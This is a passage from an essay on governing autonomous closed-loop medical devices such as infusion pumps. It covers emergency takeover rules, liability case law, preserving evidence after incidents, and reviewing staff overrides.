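| Stop the drug | Bedside clinicians only, one pump at a time | A mass stop could kill patients whom nobody could reach in time |
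| Take over | Bedside clinicians, including borrowed staff who can run the infusion; the central station may also switch pumps to the preset dose in batches, if the head of the medical care branch approves | Trained staff will be scarce, and the centre may be the first to spot a fault in every pump |
| Change the target | The patient's doctor, but not hospital command | A commander can't tell whether a target suits one patient |
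| Lock others out | IT staff may block all remote commands, after warning the wards if there is time | An attacker may be sending false commands, but the bedside controls must keep working |
| Restart automatic control | Trained bedside staff, one pump at a time, after engineers have cleared the software | The original fault may still be present in every pump |

Staff also have to know which table applies. Any clinician at the bedside should be able to declare a patient emergency, but only the incident commander, or the senior IT person on duty during an attack, should be able to declare a hospital-wide event. If a patient starts bleeding during a cyberattack, both tables apply. The patient-emergency rules should then determine who may stop the drug, take over or change the target for that patient. The block on remote commands and the engineers' check before a restart should stay in force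 because the network is still under attack.

The most debatable entry lets a remote specialist take over when nobody at the bedside responds. The specialist may act on a false reading that nobody is there to correct. Without the takeover, though, the patient stays on a device that somebody has good reason to distrust. A hospital could reduce the risk by limiting the specialist to the preset dose, or a rate close to it, until someone reaches the room.

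Most of these rules belong in hospital policy, not in the pump's software. The pump can't detect whether a doctor has ordered a stop, and requiring proof would delay the nurse when the drug really was leaking. The pump should allow the stop and record it.

### Should liability follow control?

If a patient dies because nobody took over in time, a court may have to decide who is liable. In *Who Should Govern Surgical AI?*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Singer (2026) argues, "Liability should follow control, not tradition." Manufacturers would be responsible for defects in the systems they design, train and update, and clinicians for the decisions they control. Singer expects that without clear rules of this kind, courts will blame surgeons by default for outcomes they did not cause.

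Singer was responding to a commentary in *JAMA Surgery* that called on surgeons to lead the governance of surgical AI. The commentary raised the concern that existing rules do not define human oversight for operations in which decisions take seconds. Singer shares the concern about undefined responsibility but thinks clear liability would help more than further controls before a device goes into use.

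The principle is attractive because it gives whoever can prevent the harm a reason to do so. But "control" could mean having a stop button or having a realistic chance of preventing the injury. A surgeon supervising cuts as brief as those in the Seoul experiment on rabbits would have a stop button but very little chance of preventing an injury. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

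In the earlier example of a norepinephrine pump with a failed sensor, a nurse who arrived two minutes later than usual took control of the pump 1.75 minutes too late to help a deteriorating patient. The table shows who controlled each stage of that takeover.

| Stage | Time | Who mostly controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The pump detects the fault | 30 seconds | Manufacturer |
| The nurse notices the alarm | 15 seconds | Manufacturer, hospital and nurse |
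| The nurse reaches the patient | 4 minutes | Hospital, through staffing and layout |
| The nurse understands the problem | 1 minute | Manufacturer through the display, hospital through training |
| The nurse changes the infusion | 30 seconds | Nurse |
| The drug takes effect | 3 minutes | Nobody |

The nurse mainly controlled 30 seconds out of more than nine minutes, and even an instant response at that stage would not have saved the patient. On these facts, the hospital's staffing and the manufacturer's choice of fallback deserve more attention than the nurse's conduct. That conclusion would change if the nurse had heard the alarm and finished a telephone call before responding.

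Singer's division between manufacturers and clinicians leaves out the hospital, which decides how many patients each nurse has and who receives the access code. The principle has to include the hospital to be workable.

Basing liability on who has control when the harm occurs could also encourage bad behaviour. A manufacturer could design a device to hand over control as soon as trouble starts, and a nurse might hesitate to take over from a failing pump. Courts should therefore consider who controlled each stage leading up to the harm, not just the last one.

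Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, describe a related accountability problem with diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa. They argue that whoever makes a decision is usually accountable for it, so a clinician who reviews and endorses a result remains accountable. When nobody reviews the result, they argue, accountability becomes unclear and the patient may have no recourse. One of their examples is tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where software reads chest X-rays in places without trained readers. They want human override to be a structural requirement.

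A human reviewer would give patients someone to appeal to, which they often lack now. But a reviewer with ten seconds for each X-ray would mostly be someone to blame. The same is true of a nurse whom a hospital lists as overseeing 30 pumps.

James and colleagues argue that, for emergency access to implants, models centred on the clinician allow fast action but impose liability, while mixed models leave it unclear who should act. They want clear precedence rules to prevent hesitation, and they want legal liability, clinical authority and regulators' expectations to be aligned in advance. They also suggest that regulators' silence on emergency exceptions encourages manufacturers to choose designs that limit their own liability but are worse for patients.

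### What courts and insurers have said

No court appears to have decided who is liable when a clinician fails to override a closed-loop device in time. Under ordinary US negligence law, a court would judge the clinician mainly by whether a reasonable colleague would have acted differently in the same situation. The clinician could argue that nobody could have intervened, but may have to make that argument after being sued.

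The manufacturer's liability depends partly on how the device reached the market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal premarket approval blocks most state-law claims that a device's design or labelling was unsafe. Patients can still sue over violations of federal requirements. Manufacturers generally don't have this protection for devices that reach the market as substantially equivalent to an older device. So if regulators require premarket approval for an autonomous pump, an injured patient may be able to sue only the hospital and its staff.

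*Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017) concerned a surgical robot that a surgeon controlled. The Washington Supreme Court held that the manufacturer had a duty to warn the hospital that bought the robot, as well as the surgeon, because the hospital decided which surgeons could use it. The same reasoning would support requiring manufacturers to tell hospitals how quickly staff must respond to a closed-loop pump, since hospitals set the staffing.

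Jurors' views may discourage some overrides. In a 2021 experiment, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked about 2,000 US adults to judge doctors who had received AI advice on a drug dose, in cases where the patient was harmed. When the AI advised standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it advised departing from standard care, doctors who rejected the advice gained no similar advantage. A nurse who overrides a pump giving a usual dose could therefore be judged more harshly than one who leaves it alone, though the experiment used written cases about AI advice, not devices that act on their own.

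In the European Union, a new product liability directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, and manufacturers can be liable for defects in updates they control. If a manufacturer fails to comply with a court order to disclose evidence, the court must presume the product was defective unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. This gives manufacturers a strong reason to keep usable logs and hand them over.

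Insurers seem to have published little about closed-loop devices. The American Medical Association's policy is that developers of autonomous clinical AI should accept liability for system failures and insure against it. The company behind IDx-DR, an autonomous test for diabetic eye disease, has said it accepts liability for the test's performance and carries malpractice insurance. Accepting liability is easier for a test that produces a result by itself than for a pump whose dose depends on both the controller and a nurse's settings. A pump manufacturer could still accept liability for periods of automatic control in which staff had followed the instructions, if the log recorded when those periods began and ended.

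### Preserving the evidence

When a device may have harmed a patient, the first task is to treat them, but doing so can destroy evidence. If staff switch off a pump and send it for cleaning, they may lose its settings and the tubing that caused the fault. ACCE's guidebook recommends keeping the defective device, its packaging and disposable parts, and its settings and data. If the patient still needs the drug, a nurse could photograph the screen with a hospital camera while a colleague prepares a replacement pump.

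The guidebook's response team includes an equipment engineer, a patient safety specialist, a risk manager and clinicians who know the area. IT and information security staff can join when needed. Hospitals should have procedures for nights and holidays, and a bag ready with a camera, test equipment and labels for defective devices. The guidebook also recommends an annual mock incident. For a closed-loop pump, the exercise could include retrieving the pump's log, since staff may otherwise learn during a real investigation that only the manufacturer can read it.

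A log can be accurate and still make the wrong person look responsible. For example, it might record that a nurse cut the norepinephrine just before the patient collapsed, but not that the pump was displaying a falsely high blood pressure at the time. The log should therefore record both what the user did and what the user could see, including any alarms and rejected commands.

### Reviewing overrides and missed takeovers

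For serious cases, a hospital could copy the five-working-day deadline from the ambulance policies and check immediately for any fault that might affect other patients. The reviewers should talk to the bedside and remote staff separately before comparing their accounts with the log. Otherwise a junior nurse may defer to the specialist's version of events.

Staff will report more openly if they don't expect punishment, and the Veterans Health Administration calls for non-punitive instructions on reporting device problems. Its hospitals give close calls (errors that could have hurt someone but didn't) the same scrutiny as events that caused injury. A hospital's promise not to discipline staff for honest mistakes doesn't bind prosecutors. Vaught reported her error promptly, and after her conviction many nurses feared that colleagues would hide theirs. In 2024, Kentucky passed a law protecting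 health workers from criminal liability for most errors, with exceptions for conduct such as gross negligence.

James and colleagues recommend recording failed attempts at emergency access as well as successful ones. Hospitals should go further and review cases in which nobody tried to override a device that was plainly failing. If hospitals review only overrides, only staff who act have to explain themselves, which gives a nurse who is unsure about a pump another reason to leave it alone.
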